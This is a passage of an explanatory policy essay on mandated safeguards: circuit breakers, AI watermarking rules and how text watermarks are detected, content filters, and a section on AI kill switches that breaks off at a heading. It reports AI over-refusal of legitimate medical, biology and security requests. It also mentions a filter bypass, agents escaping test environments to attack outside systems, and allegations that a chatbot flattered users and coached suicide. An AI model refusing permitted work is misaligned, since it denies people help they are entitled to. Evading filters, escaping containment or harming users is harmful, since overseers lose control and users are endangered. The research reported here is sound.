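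But another analysis of intraday trading in China found no magnet effect, and found that the thresholds weren't easy to reach. The breaker was in force for only four days and tripped on two of them. Nobody can observe how fast the market would have fallen on those two days without it. The seven-minute fall suggests a magnet effect, but we can't tell how much of the selling came from fear of the halt and how much from fear of what large shareholders were about to do. The magnet effect probably made both days worse, though the evidence doesn't show by how much.

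In the model, halts harm investors who trade for sensible reasons, such as sharing risk, but can help when much of the trading is irrational speculation. Bongaerts, De Luca and Van Achter (2024), in *Circuit breakers and market runs*, compare a falling market to a bank run, with people rushing to sell mainly because they expect others to. A halt is the standard way to interrupt such a run, although they describe circuit breakers as poorly understood. Individual investors dominate trading in China, so a well-designed halt might have helped more there than in most markets.

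The thresholds were more clearly a mistake than the circuit breaker itself. Analysts and investors complained that they were too low and too close together. After the first halt, a further fall of about 2 percent closed the market for the day. American market-wide halts come at falls of 7, 13 and 20 percent, and only the last closes the market until the next day. Hui Chen, one of the economists behind the model, told MIT Sloan that the Chinese breaker was "clearly not a successful experiment", but also asked whether a different design could have prevented the problem.

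### Graded and all-or-nothing responses

Germany's old rule made solar systems shut off at any frequency above 50.2 hertz, so a slight surplus of power triggered the same loss of output as a severe one. A graded response reduces output in proportion to the surplus. It also gives grid operators time to watch output fall and adjust other power stations before the next reduction.

The Chinese breaker shows that adding a step is not enough. It paused trading at 5 percent and closed the market for the day at 7, but the thresholds were so close that the pause mostly served as a warning to sell before the closure. Traders also react to a threshold before the market reaches it, whereas an inverter does nothing until the frequency reaches its setting, so Germany could publish all 16 cut-off frequencies without affecting how the inverters behaved. A market regulator can't rely on spreading out the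 thresholds in the same way, but it can keep the first halts short and set the threshold for a full-day closure much further away. In the model, the damage comes from being unable to trade, so a brief pause should frighten investors less than a closure.

A gradual reduction can also be the wrong response. Just before the Iberian blackout, large Spanish solar and wind plants lowered their output by about 500 megawatts. Because of the fixed-proportion rule, they also absorbed less reactive power, and the voltage rose. The grid needed plants to absorb more reactive power as voltage increased, which many could have done if Spain had required it. Anyone writing a shut-off rule, including one for AI systems, has to work out what happens when everything the rule covers responds at once.

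A solar system with a dangerous fault should still disconnect completely, and losing one system does the grid no harm. Germany's new standard also keeps a final cut-off at 51.5 hertz. If 9 gigawatts of solar power gradually reduced its output until the frequency reached that level, about 4.3 gigawatts would still disconnect at once, more than the European reserve. But that loss is much less likely, because the frequency would have to rise seven and a half times as far above 50 hertz as the old rule allowed.

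## Required watermarks and labels on AI-generated content

Since August 2026, companies that launch a generative AI system in the European Union have had to mark its output so that software can recognise it as artificial. On 2 December the duty extended to systems already on the market. A faulty mark can mislead people about who wrote an essay or whether a photograph is real, though it doesn't injure them as the early airbags did.

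### What Article 50 requires

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires providers, the companies that offer AI systems, to add machine-readable marks to the text, images, audio and video their systems generate. Deployers, the organisations that use these systems professionally, must put a visible label on deepfakes. They must also label AI-written text on matters of public interest, unless someone has reviewed it and takes editorial responsibility.

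The providers' duty is a performance standard that requires marking and detection to be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as is technically feasible, without naming a technique. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain these terms. A reliable method can tell AI content from other content in normal conditions, and a robust one can still do so after ordinary editing or a deliberate attack. An interoperable method works across different companies' systems, and an effective one helps people recognise artificial content. The guidelines set no maximum error rate, but they require providers to offer a way to detect the mark as well as the mark itself.

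Providers don't have to mark source code, very short outputs, or text that the AI has only corrected or translated, but they must mark summaries and substantial rewrites. Breaking the rules can cost a company up to €15 million or 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, as Jarovsky (2026) notes in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*. Small firms face the lower of the two limits.

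### The code of practice

Six independent experts wrote a voluntary code on how to meet these four requirements. The Commission published it on 10 June 2026 and judged it adequate on 8 July, according to Morais Leitão's *Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026). Under the code, most content should carry both digitally signed metadata and a watermark that people can't perceive, because no single technique yet meets all four requirements.

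The drafters changed the code's requirements several times. Their first draft, in December 2025, required several layers of marking without specifying them. It also required fingerprinting (keeping a record of outputs to compare with suspect files) or logging where necessary. The March 2026 draft settled on two layers and made fingerprinting and logging optional, according to the Commission's *Commission publishes second draft of Code of Practice on Marking and Labelling* (2026). That draft also required images, audio and video to carry a watermark that anyone could read. The final code instead requires signatories to make different companies' watermark detectors work together by 2 February 2027, and lists such a watermark as one of four ways to do so. Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026) traces these changes.

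Ordinary text needs only a watermark, since it loses any metadata when someone copies it. The requirement applies from 200 tokens (words or pieces of words), or about 150 English words. Detection must normally be free, but PPC Land (2026) reports that companies may restrict text detectors to verified experts, such as journalists, researchers and the police, because text watermarks are less reliable.

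### California and China

California's AI Transparency Act, signed in 2024, covers generative AI systems with more than a million monthly users. An amendment in October 2025 delayed its start from January to August 2026 and added duties for online platforms and camera makers that begin later. China's *Measures for Labelling AI-Generated Synthetic Content* (2025), issued by the Cyberspace Administration of China and three other agencies, took effect almost a year before the European rules.

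| | European Union | California | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 August 2026, or 2 December for older systems | 2 August 2026 | 1 September 2025 |
| Hidden marks | Text, images, audio and video | Images, audio and video | Metadata in generated files; watermarks encouraged |
| Visible labels | Deployers label deepfakes and some text | Providers must offer users a label | Providers label content that might confuse the public |
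| Online platforms | No duty under Article 50 | Must look for and display origin data from 2027 | Must check for marks and label posts |

The Chinese rules also account for uncertainty by using three labels. A platform labels a post as AI-generated if it finds the metadata, as possibly AI-generated if only the uploader says so, and as suspected if the platform detects signs of AI. The suspected label catches more unmarked fakes, but it will also catch some real photographs.

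### Signed metadata

Metadata is information stored in a file alongside its content. To sign it, the AI company's software computes a hash of the file, a short string of characters that changes if anyone alters the file. The software then signs the hash and a statement such as "made with AI", using a key that only the company holds. Anyone can use the matching public key to check that the company signed the statement and that nobody has changed the file since.

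This check is very hard to fool while the signature is intact, but the signature is easily lost. A screenshot creates a new file without it, and many platforms discard metadata when they compress an upload. A watermark is part of the image or sound itself, so it can survive some copying and compression, though it usually holds less information than metadata.

### How a text watermark works

A language model writes one token at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary and picks one, usually from several that would fit. A watermark slightly biases these choices. Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023) describe the best-known method in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*:

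1. The software combines a secret key with the preceding token to produce a pseudorandom number.
2. It uses that number to divide the vocabulary into favoured tokens and the rest. The division changes at every step.
3. It raises the probability of the favoured tokens a little, and the model chooses as usual.
4. A detector with the same key later reconstructs each division and counts how many favoured tokens the text contains.

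Someone writing without the model doesn't know the divisions and will hit favoured tokens only by luck. The detector measures how far the count exceeds luck:

z = (G − γT) ÷ √(Tγ(1 − γ))

Here z is the detection score, T is the number of tokens checked, G is the number of favoured tokens among them, and γ is the share of the vocabulary favoured at each step. The product γT is the number of favoured tokens expected by chance, and the square root is the standard deviation of that number, the typical size of a chance fluctuation.

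Suppose a text has 200 tokens, half the vocabulary is favoured, and the detector counts 140 favoured tokens. Luck would give about 100, with a standard deviation of √50, or 7.07. The score is

z = (140 − 100) ÷ 7.07 ≈ 5.7

An unmarked text would score this high about once in 130 million tries if each token were an independent coin toss. Real writing repeats phrases, so its tokens aren't fully independent, and a well-designed detector counts each repeated phrase only once.

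In a shorter text with the same share of favoured tokens, chance is a much more plausible explanation.

| Tokens | Favoured tokens | z | Chance for an unmarked text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 14 | 1.8 | 1 in 17 |
| 50 | 35 | 2.8 | 1 in 300 |
| 100 | 70 | 4.0 | 1 in 25,000 |
| 200 | 140 | 5.7 | 1 in 130 million |

A watermark is harder to detect when the subject leaves the model almost no choice of words, as in a list of capital cities. A text in which only 60 percent of the tokens are favoured needs 400 tokens to reach a score of 4, compared with 100 tokens at 70 percent.

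According to Search Engine Journal, Claude, the AI model made by Anthropic, uses a version of SynthID-Text, a method that Google DeepMind published in 2024. The method runs a small tournament between candidate tokens, using numbers derived from a secret key to decide the winners. Its detector computes a different score, but it also looks for a pattern that chance would rarely produce and needs enough text to find it.

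The best evidence suggests that watermarking text by biasing a model's word choices does not noticeably worsen the writing. *Scalable Watermarking for Identifying Large Language Model Outputs* (Dathathri, See and colleagues, 2024) compared ratings of almost 20 million responses from Google's Gemini, with and without the watermark, and found no meaningful difference. Critics of the European rules said that this biasing must reduce quality. Kalina Bontcheva, who co-chaired the drafting of the code, replied that quality suffers only in very short texts, which is why the threshold is 200 tokens (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109*).

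### Detection outside the laboratory

A watermark detector's false-positive rate, the share of unmarked texts it wrongly flags, depends on the threshold score its operator sets. With a threshold of 4, it would wrongly flag about 3 in 100,000 human-written essays. Lowering the threshold to 2 would catch more short or edited AI texts, but it would also raise the number of wrongly flagged essays to about 2,300 in 100,000. Checking for many companies' watermarks also raises the rate. A detector that looks for 20 independent marks, each with a threshold of 4, would wrongly flag about one in 1,600 unmarked texts.

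Editing weakens a watermark but often doesn't erase it. In *On the Reliability of Watermarks for Large Language Models* (2023), Kirchenbauer and colleagues had people thoroughly paraphrase watermarked text. The detector still found the watermark after processing an average of 800 tokens, with a false-positive rate of one in 100,000. This result is encouraging for long documents but doesn't help much with short social media posts. According to The Free Press Journal, researchers have also shown that people can sometimes remove or forge such watermarks.

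These are laboratory results for published methods, and companies' own systems may do better or worse. As of August 2026, Anthropic had not published a false-positive rate or said how many words its detector needs, according to GeekWire. The code has no common test to settle the matter, whereas early airbags all had to pass the same crash test, although it was the wrong one. Garina (2026), in *The EU's AI Transparency Code of Practice, Explained*, says providers will at first have to rely on their own testing.

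A mark is also useless if nobody adds it or checks for it. Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig (2025) examined 50 widely used image generators and found adequate watermarking in only 38 percent. In October 2025, The Washington Post uploaded an AI-generated video with signed metadata to eight social media platforms, and only one told users that it wasn't real. Both tests came before the European duty began, and the large gaps in voluntary marking are a good argument for requiring it.

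Waiting for a better watermark would also have had a lasting drawback, because nobody can reliably go back and mark the billions of images and texts already in circulation, and the EU doesn't ask companies to try. A determined fraudster can use a model that adds no marks, but most people use popular services without modifying them. A mark that catches only careless fakes still helps a news desk check a supposed photograph of an earthquake.

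### Honest authors accused of cheating

Teachers and editors already use software that guesses from a text's style whether AI wrote it. In *GPT Detectors Are Biased Against Non-Native English Writers* (2023), Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues tested seven such programs on 91 essays by people taking an English-language exam. On average, the programs wrongly flagged 61 percent of the essays as AI-written. A watermark detector doesn't judge style, so it should make far fewer mistakes of this kind. If schools replaced their current software with watermark detectors, they would probably accuse fewer innocent students.

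Even when a detector correctly finds a watermark, its user can draw the wrong conclusion. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) reports that human writing may carry Claude's mark even if Claude only proofread, formatted or translated it. If a researcher writes a paper in Portuguese and has Claude translate it, Article 50 doesn't require a mark on the translation, but the watermark may be there because Claude chose the English words. A journal that found it could easily suspect that Claude had written the paper. A stricter detection threshold wouldn't prevent this mistake, because the watermark really is there.

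Quotations can cause the same trouble by carrying the watermark into someone else's document, according to Campus Technology's *Anthropic Adding Invisible Watermarks to Claude-Generated Text* (2026). The philosopher Brian Earp and three colleagues argue that even perfect detection would reveal little about how much thought the human author contributed (Earp, 2026, *Watermarks are not the solution*).

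Anthropic says that its mark isn't definitive proof that Claude wrote a text, and it limits access to its detector. Limited access should prevent some casual accusations, but Anthropic lists educational organisations among the eligible groups, and they have the most reason to look for cheating. A student without access couldn't check an essay before handing it in. The marks also don't expire, so a university could test a first-year essay two years later. False accusations are therefore possible, but text watermarks are too new for anyone to know how often they happen.

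### Trust in unmarked fakes

If people get used to seeing labels on AI content, they may assume that anything without one is real. Psychologists call a similar reaction to fact-checks the implied truth effect. In *The Implied Truth Effect*, Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020) asked 1,568 Americans whether they would consider sharing various headlines. One group saw "false" stamped on some of the false headlines, and another group also saw "true" stamped on some of the true ones.

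| Group | Would share false headlines with a warning | Would share false headlines without a warning |
|---|---|---|
| No labels | – | 29.8% |
| Warnings only | 16.1% | 36.2% |
| Warnings and "true" stamps | 13.7% | 26.9% |

The warnings worked on the headlines that had them, but people became more willing to share false headlines that didn't. *Real Solutions for Fake News?* (Clayton et al., 2020), however, reported that similar tags had no effect on how accurate people thought untagged headlines were. An effect on untagged headlines is therefore plausible but may be small, and neither experiment tested labels about AI.

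Marks on AI content create the conditions for this effect. Content from older models and from models whose developers ignore the law will carry no mark, although it may be entirely artificial. The results from the group that also saw "true" stamps suggest marking authentic content as well. California will move in this direction in 2028, when makers of new cameras and phones must offer an option to record a picture's origin in the file.

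### Doubts about true content

Labels can also make people distrust things that are true. In *People Are Skeptical of Headlines Labeled as AI-Generated, Even If True or Human-Made*, Altay and Gilardi (2024) tested this with 4,976 people in the United States and Britain. The "AI-generated" label lowered people's belief in headlines and willingness to share them, whether true or false. The effect was about a third as large as that of labelling a headline false. Participants seemed to assume that "AI-generated" meant a machine had written the headline with no human supervision.

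In 2024, Meta labeled real photographs "Made with AI" when people had only retouched them. Photographers complained, and within months the company changed the wording to "AI info". The software had correctly found metadata from an editing tool, but that metadata didn't justify the original label.

The EU's optional icons partly address this, because they distinguish "AI generated" from "AI modified". In the Commission's user tests, icons with such words were clearer than an icon alone. Defenders of labelling can also fairly say that labels are meant to reduce trust somewhat. A viewer should be more careful with a realistic video once they know a computer made it. The harm comes when a label leads people to reject an accurate report. Altay and Gilardi found that this does happen, though the effect is modest.

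### People exposed by metadata

Metadata can reveal more than a photographer intends. In 2012, location data in a photograph published by Vice revealed where the software entrepreneur John McAfee, who was avoiding the police in Belize, was hiding. AI marks needn't include such data, but a detailed record of who made a file, when and with what tools could endanger a dissident or a witness to a crime.

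WITNESS (2026), a human rights group that helps people use video as evidence, objected to the second draft of the code on these grounds. It said that the most widely applicable measure, on signed metadata, didn't mention privacy, and that the EU's data protection law wasn't enough. The final code tells companies that add extra information to leave out private details unless they are strictly necessary or the user asks for them. Under the guidelines, companies shouldn't process information about a creator in order to mark content, because marking concerns how the content was made. Detectors must delete whatever people submit as soon as they finish checking it.

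Anthropic says its text watermark carries no identifying information and can't be traced to a person or a conversation. China's rules are less protective, because a provider that supplies content without a visible label at a user's request must keep a log of who received it for at least six months. The risk of identifying users therefore comes mainly from metadata and company records, and it depends heavily on the country. There is little evidence so far that AI marks themselves have exposed anyone.

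### How much room the code leaves for better methods

The AI Act should adapt fairly well because it specifies results. Providers must keep updating their methods as the technology improves, and the Commission can revise its guidelines. According to Bristows' *The European Commission's Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, the code lets signatories use a different technique if they can show it works at least as well. The AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, will review the code at least every two years.

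Still, the code comes much closer to a design standard than the Act does, and the law pushes companies to sign it. A company that doesn't sign must show that its own methods are adequate, may need to compare them with the code's, measure by measure, and should expect more requests for information. Signing is easier, though it is not a safe harbour, as Faegre Drinker's *EU AI Act* (2026) points out. The European Commission (2026) lists 95 signatories to the section for providers, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI.

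The code is most likely to lock in today's method for metadata. It doesn't name a standard, but IPTC (2026), which sets technical standards for news media, says that only C2PA meets the code's description. C2PA is a format for signed records that OpenAI and Anthropic already use. The truck-brake rule of 1975 similarly named no device but left most manufacturers with only one practical choice. C2PA is at least an open standard that its developers can revise, and a shared format lets one program check files from many companies.

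Watermarks have more room to change, though the large companies are already converging on similar methods. OpenAI uses Google's SynthID for images, and Claude's text watermark is a version of SynthID-Text. A serious flaw in a shared method could affect several companies at once, as the flaw in Takata's airbag inflators did. But the image and text versions work differently, so a flaw in one wouldn't necessarily affect the other.

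Companies can change a watermark much faster than a carmaker can replace an airbag, because a software update covers all later output. But texts and pictures with the old mark stay in circulation, so detectors will have to recognise both old and new marks. The February 2027 deadline may make change harder, since companies will have to connect their detectors before the EU has finished its technical standards for marking. Those standards were still in preparation when the December deadline passed, according to 凤凰网's *欧盟AI法案内容标记义务12月2日生效，未标记最高罚全球营收3%* (2026). If the standards describe C2PA and current watermarks in too much detail, the alternatives the code now permits could become much harder to use.

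## Required content filters in AI systems

Unlike a watermark, a content filter can withhold AI-generated content. A filter that is too strict may refuse a nurse's question about a drug, while one that is too lax may let a chatbot help a teenager plan a suicide. China and California already require filters, and eight American states are suing OpenAI because they think ChatGPT doesn't protect people enough.

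### Where filtering happens

A developer can remove dangerous material from the training data so the model never learns it. The developer can also train the model to decline certain requests, or add classifiers, smaller AI systems that check what a user types and what the model writes, and block either. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes combining several such layers because none is reliable alone.

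A company that removed too much from the training data has to train the model again, but it can replace a classifier within weeks. Outsiders often can't tell which layer of filtering blocked an answer. *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (Okonkwo, Hodgson and colleagues, 2026) examined 305 specialist medical questions that Anthropic's model refused. In 266 cases the response was blank, which suggests that a classifier stopped the question before the model wrote anything. In the other 39, the model had already produced substantial clinical reasoning when something blocked the response.

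### Missed dangers and false positives

A classifier gives each message a score, and the operator chooses the score at which it acts. Suppose people send a chatbot 10 million messages, and 1,000 of them are dangerous. A filter that catches 99 percent of the dangerous messages and wrongly flags 1 percent of the harmless ones raises 990 true alarms. It also raises about 100,000 false ones, because nearly all the messages are harmless and 1 percent of them is a large number. In general:

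share of alarms that are real = d × s ÷ (d × s + (1 − d) × f)

Here d is the share of messages that are dangerous, s is the share of dangerous messages the filter catches, and f is the share of harmless messages it flags. When d is 0.0001, fewer than one in 100 flagged messages is dangerous. The table shows how the same hypothetical filter might perform at three settings.

| Setting | Dangerous messages missed | False alarms | Alarms that are real |
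|---|---|---|---|
| Strict (catches 99.9%, flags 5%) | 1 | about 500,000 | 0.2% |
| Middle (catches 99%, flags 1%) | 10 | about 100,000 | 1% |
| Lenient (catches 90%, flags 0.1%) | 100 | about 10,000 | 8% |

The right setting depends on what happens after an alarm. If the chatbot only adds a crisis line number to its answer, 100,000 false alarms do little harm, but if it refuses to answer, it turns away 100,000 harmless requests. Even the strict setting may be justified, though, if a single missed message could help someone build a biological weapon.

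Anthropic sets its classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless, so that a request that narrowly gets past them is unlikely to be dangerous. It calls this a "safety margin". In June 2026, after Amazon researchers found a way around the security filter of Claude Fable 5, the US government restricted access to the model. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique more than 99 percent of the time, but acknowledged that it also flags more harmless coding requests.

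A better filter can reduce both kinds of error. If a second filter of the same accuracy checked only the messages that the first had flagged, and its mistakes were unrelated to the first's, about 980 true alarms and 1,000 false ones would remain. Both filters would probably misclassify many of the same phrases, though, so the second would remove fewer false alarms.

### Filters in American schools and libraries

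Governments required content filters long before chatbots. The Children's Internet Protection Act, which Congress passed in 2000, requires schools and libraries that receive certain federal internet subsidies to install them. The filters must block obscene images and child pornography for all users, and other sexual images that are harmful to minors when a minor is using the computer. The Act sets no limit on how much else a filter may block.

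In a 2002 study for the Journal of the American Medical Association, Caroline Richardson, Paul Resnick and colleagues tested seven filtering products and measured how many pornographic sites and how many health sites they blocked at different settings.

| Setting | Pornographic sites blocked | Health sites blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Least restrictive | 87% | 1.4% |
| Intermediate | 90% | 5% |
| Most restrictive | 91% | 24% |

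The strictest setting blocked only slightly more pornography than the most lenient one, but 17 times as many health sites. A library could comply with the law while blocking few health sites if someone chose the setting carefully. Many schools apparently didn't, as *Fencing Out Knowledge*, a 2014 report for the American Library Association, found that they often blocked far more than the Act required. The association was not neutral, since it had fought the law in court, but the 2002 tests show how easily a strict setting could block too much.

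The Supreme Court upheld the Act for libraries in 2003, partly because an adult can ask a librarian to turn the filter off. This takes little effort, but it means asking a stranger for access to a page that may be about something private.

### California's rule for companion chatbots

California's SB 243 bars operators from letting a companion chatbot talk to users without maintaining a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm, according to the law's text in AGORA's *California SB 243 (Companion Chatbots 2025)* (2025). If a user expresses suicidal thoughts, the protocol must refer them to a crisis service, such as a hotline. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* notes that operators must also publish the protocol.

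Operators can hardly refer people to a hotline without some way to recognise suicidal messages, though the law does not specify a technology. ZwillGen, a law firm, suggests that operators may need to monitor conversations in real time. From July 2027, operators must also report each year how many crisis referrals they made.

The number of referrals will be hard to interpret. A high count could mean that a chatbot serves many people in distress, or that it sends the hotline number to anyone who mentions *Romeo and Juliet*. The annual report to California doesn't have to include estimates of how many referrals were unnecessary or how many people in danger never got one.

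### China's two-sided test

China's standard for generative AI services, GB/T 45654-2025, took effect in November 2025 and requires filtering at every stage. According to the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), companies must filter all training data and train the model to produce safe content. They must also check what users type with keyword lists, classifiers or other means. The standard lists 31 kinds of risk, including the disclosure of trade secrets, discrimination, and incitement to overthrow the socialist system.

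It also tries to prevent needless refusals. A model must refuse questions that are obviously extreme or obviously invite illegal content, and answer all others. To test this, a company builds two banks of at least 500 questions each and updates them at least once a month. Assessors draw at least 300 questions from each bank.

| Question bank | Required result |
|---|---|
| Questions the model should refuse | Refuses at least 95% |
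| Questions the model should answer | Refuses no more than 5% |

The second bank covers subjects that a cautious company would be tempted to have its chatbot avoid entirely, such as China's political system, ethnic groups, history, gender and health. A chatbot that refused all questions about history would fail.

The limits are still loose. If a model also refused 5 percent of ordinary messages, it would turn away 500,000 requests out of 10 million. The actual number should be lower, because most messages are less sensitive than the test questions. With a sample of 300, a model that wrongly refuses 6 percent of such questions on average would still pass about a quarter of the time. The thresholds are in an appendix marked "for reference", so they aren't strictly binding, but companies have a reason to meet them because the standard supports the registration of AI services with the authorities.

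A foreign legislature could copy the two-sided test without copying the list of forbidden subjects. The list matters a great deal in China, because a model can pass both parts of the test and still censor political speech as the government wants.

### Over-refusal in medicine and biology

Most AI models rarely refuse medical questions. *HealMed* (2026) asked four models open-ended medical questions in nine languages and counted explicit refusals. GPT-5.4 refused 0.06 percent and Gemini-3-Flash none. GPT-4o had the highest rate, 0.44 percent, mostly because it refused more often in Swahili and Zulu. *Faithfulness vs. Safety* (2026) gave models false medical evidence and found no refusals among 1,600 sampled answers, although some questions were potentially hazardous. For ordinary medical use, too little caution may be the larger problem.

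Claude Fable 5 was an exception when Anthropic released it in June 2026. Okonkwo and colleagues compared it with GPT-5 and two earlier Claude models on four sets of written questions.

| Question set | Refused by Fable 5 | Highest rate among the other three |
|---|---|---|
| Medical licensing exam | 17.4% | 0.4% |
| Biomedical research papers | 20.0% | 0.0% |
| Specialist board exams | 12.4% | 0.3% |
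| Rare disease diagnosis | 99.4% | 0.0% |

In the rare-disease test, which asked for ten possible diagnoses based on a list of symptoms, Fable 5 refused 1,115 of 1,122 cases. Most of the questions it refused on the licensing exam were about basic science, and few were especially difficult. All three of the other models correctly answered 83 percent of the questions that Fable 5 refused or got wrong.

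Anthropic had expected this. No law required the filter. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company chose to block almost all biology questions at launch because it feared the model could significantly help someone develop a biological weapon, and building a more precise classifier first would have delayed the release by weeks or months. In the company's apps, a blocked question goes to a less capable model. In Okonkwo and colleagues' tests, which used the programming interface, no other model took over, so the user got no answer.

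In August, Anthropic replaced the classifier with one that sent about 85 percent fewer biology requests to the weaker model. The company says it checked that the new version still generally caught dangerous requests. If so, the change was what Wiener called "risk-superior", because it reduced one danger without increasing the other. The filter still blocks much of virology, toxicology and drug design, and Anthropic doesn't recommend Fable 5 or 5.1 for professional biology research.

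How often a model refuses says little about how well it separates dangerous requests from harmless ones. Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026), in *RefusalBench*, gave 19 models 141 requests for help with protein design. The requests came in groups of three with the same task but different targets, such as a human protein, a tuberculosis protein and a bacterial toxin. Refusal rates ranged from 0.1 to 94.6 percent. To measure judgement, they used a statistic called Youden's J:

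J = share of risky requests refused − share of harmless requests refused

A model scores zero if it refuses everything or refuses nothing. Grok 4.20 had the best score, 0.79, but only the seventh-highest refusal rate. Claude Opus 4.7's score was 65 percent lower than earlier versions', with no improvement in detecting risky requests. The measure is limited because a scientist may have a good reason to study a toxin, so refusing that request isn't necessarily correct.

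### Over-refusal in computer security

People who defend computer networks use many of the same words as people who attack them. In *Defensive Refusal Bias*, Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026) studied 2,390 requests that student teams sent to AI models while defending live systems in an American college competition. The models refused 12.2 percent of the requests, a figure that includes vague or evasive answers. They refused 43.8 percent of requests about system hardening, which means closing off ways into a computer. They also refused 30.5 percent of requests containing words such as "exploit" or "payload", compared with 11.2 percent of the others.

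The models refused 21.8 percent of requests in which students explained that they were authorised, and 13.7 percent of the same requests when the researchers removed the explanation. The models may have learned that attackers often claim to be security researchers. Treating such claims with caution is reasonable because a chatbot can't check them, which is a good argument for verifying people outside the conversation. Anthropic has a programme that verifies life scientists and then gives them looser filters.

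The models in this study are from 2024, so the exact rates are out of date. But *Redeploying Fable 5* describes the same kind of error in 2026. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that Fable 5 refused nearly all the biology and cybersecurity questions from the testing company Vals AI.

None of this research shows that a refusal injured anyone. Okonkwo's and Weidener's teams used test questions, and the security study used networks from a competition. After a refusal, many people can rephrase the question or use another model. An automated agent may not be able to, and Campbell and colleagues warn that such an agent could fail silently and leave a system exposed.

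A safer model also doesn't necessarily refuse more instructions. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) tested 72 models controlling a health-care robot. On average, the models refused 11.9 percent of harmless instructions, but those that refused more of these were not noticeably better at avoiding dangerous ones.

### Unequal error rates

A filter with a low average error rate can still fail one group much more often than others. In *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) sent five million queries to five commercial services that detect hate speech. The services often treated words for a group, such as "black", as signs of hate. They wrongly flagged posts about Black, Jewish, Muslim and LGBTQIA+ people, including posts that opposed hatred. They also missed hate speech that used coded language. People in these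 groups therefore had legitimate speech blocked and got less protection from hate speech.

Bias can also enter during training. Developers often use a reward model, a program that scores possible answers, to teach a chatbot which ones people prefer. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) found that reward models matched human preferences about 4 percent less accurately for texts in African American Language than for those in White Mainstream English, and often gave the African American Language texts lower scores. This could affect what a chatbot learns to refuse, although the study didn't test refusals.

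The evidence about chatbots themselves is harder to interpret. In *Dialect vs Demographics*, Haq and Saldías (2026) asked Google's Gemma 3 12B to complete sentences about politics, religion, race and gender. The refusal rate was 7.5 percentage points higher when the user claimed to be a Black man than when he claimed to be white. Most of the refusals disappeared when the request imitated African American English instead of stating the user's identity.

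Leaving out the user's biography, rather than the dialect, seems to have made most of the difference in what Haq and Saldías call a "dialect jailbreak". The model gave 630 evasive answers when the user said he was Black, 116 to the dialect version, and 95 to a standard English version; the last two had no biography. Only 38 of the 1,743 refusals in the experiment were outright, and the rest were evasions such as asking for the full prompt. A second model refused nothing. The result is a good reason to test filters with different users, but it doesn't establish how large the problem is in commercial chatbots.

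### Scripted crisis messages

The referrals in SB 243 are meant to help people in distress, but whether they do depends partly on the message. In 2019, Jaroszewski, Morris and Nock published a randomised trial on Koko, a peer-support app that used software to detect users in crisis. Some users got a list of crisis services, and others also got a short automated exchange about their reasons for not wanting to call. The second group was 23 percent more likely to report using a service. Many people didn't answer the follow-up questions, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

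The trial suggests that a scripted message can help, but that a phone number alone is not the best message. California's SB 243 lets operators use a better one. The trial doesn't show how people react when a companion chatbot they have confided in for months suddenly switches to a script. Some might feel dismissed and stop talking, especially if the chatbot also ended the conversation, which the law doesn't require.

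### The lawsuits over too little protection

On 14 October 2026, the attorneys general of Arkansas, Arizona, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI in their own state courts under consumer protection law. They argue that the company designed ChatGPT to be agreeable to win people's trust. Platformer's *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) reports that they allege the chatbot then reinforced delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and helped users plan violent attacks. They also allege that it coached people to commit suicide, according to AsiaOne's *States sue AI giant OpenAI, saying its popular chatbot is hurting children* (2026).

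OpenAI replied that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections", including parental controls and reminders to take a break, and that no system can be perfect. Florida sued in June and British Columbia in September, and dozens of private cases are under way. These are allegations, and a court may find that ChatGPT did not cause a particular death. But the alleged injuries are far more serious than any in the research on over-refusal, and they are a strong argument against waiting for a perfect filter.

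A filter would address only part of what the states describe. A classifier can catch a request for a lethal dose, but it will have more trouble with a chatbot that agrees a little too readily with a delusional person every day for three months, because each message may look harmless. If the fault lies in training the model to please people, the company has to change the training.

The lawsuits also give companies good reason to choose strict filter settings, because people harmed by too little filtering are easier to identify than people harmed by too much. A family can sue over an answer that preceded a death, but someone who was refused an answer about a rare disease will seldom know how the refusal harmed them. The reverse was true of airbags, where investigators could name the people killed by the device but not most of the people it saved.

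### Filters and the airbag test

If a government tested filters only on dangerous prompts, it would repeat the mistake of testing airbags only with a dummy of an average man. A chatbot that refused every message would get a perfect score. Certification would give companies no reason to spend money on reducing false positives, just as it gave carmakers no credit for protecting children. China's bank of questions that a model should answer works like the child dummies that NHTSA later added, because both test for harm that the safeguard itself might cause.

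The comparison is weaker in other ways. An airbag that hits a child can kill at once, while a refusal usually leaves a person no worse off than if the chatbot didn't exist. Mistakes in filters are also much quicker to fix. Anthropic replaced its biology classifier two months after launch, whereas it took 15 years from the first confirmed airbag death for advanced airbags to reach every new vehicle.

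A filter is harder to test than an airbag, however. A concrete barrier behaves the same way in every crash, but people who want to get past a filter keep changing their wording, so a fixed set of dangerous prompts soon goes out of date. People also disagree about which questions an AI system should refuse, whereas everyone agreed that an airbag should not kill a child. Whoever writes the two lists of test questions makes that decision for every company that has to pass the test.

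## Required emergency shutdown of AI systems

An emergency kill switch can cut off everyone who uses a model at once, whereas a content filter's mistake usually deprives one person of one answer. In the second half of 2026, lawmakers in California and Washington proposed requiring such switches in response to incidents in which AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks by themselves, broke out of test environments and attacked other organisations' computers.

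### What a kill switch can stop

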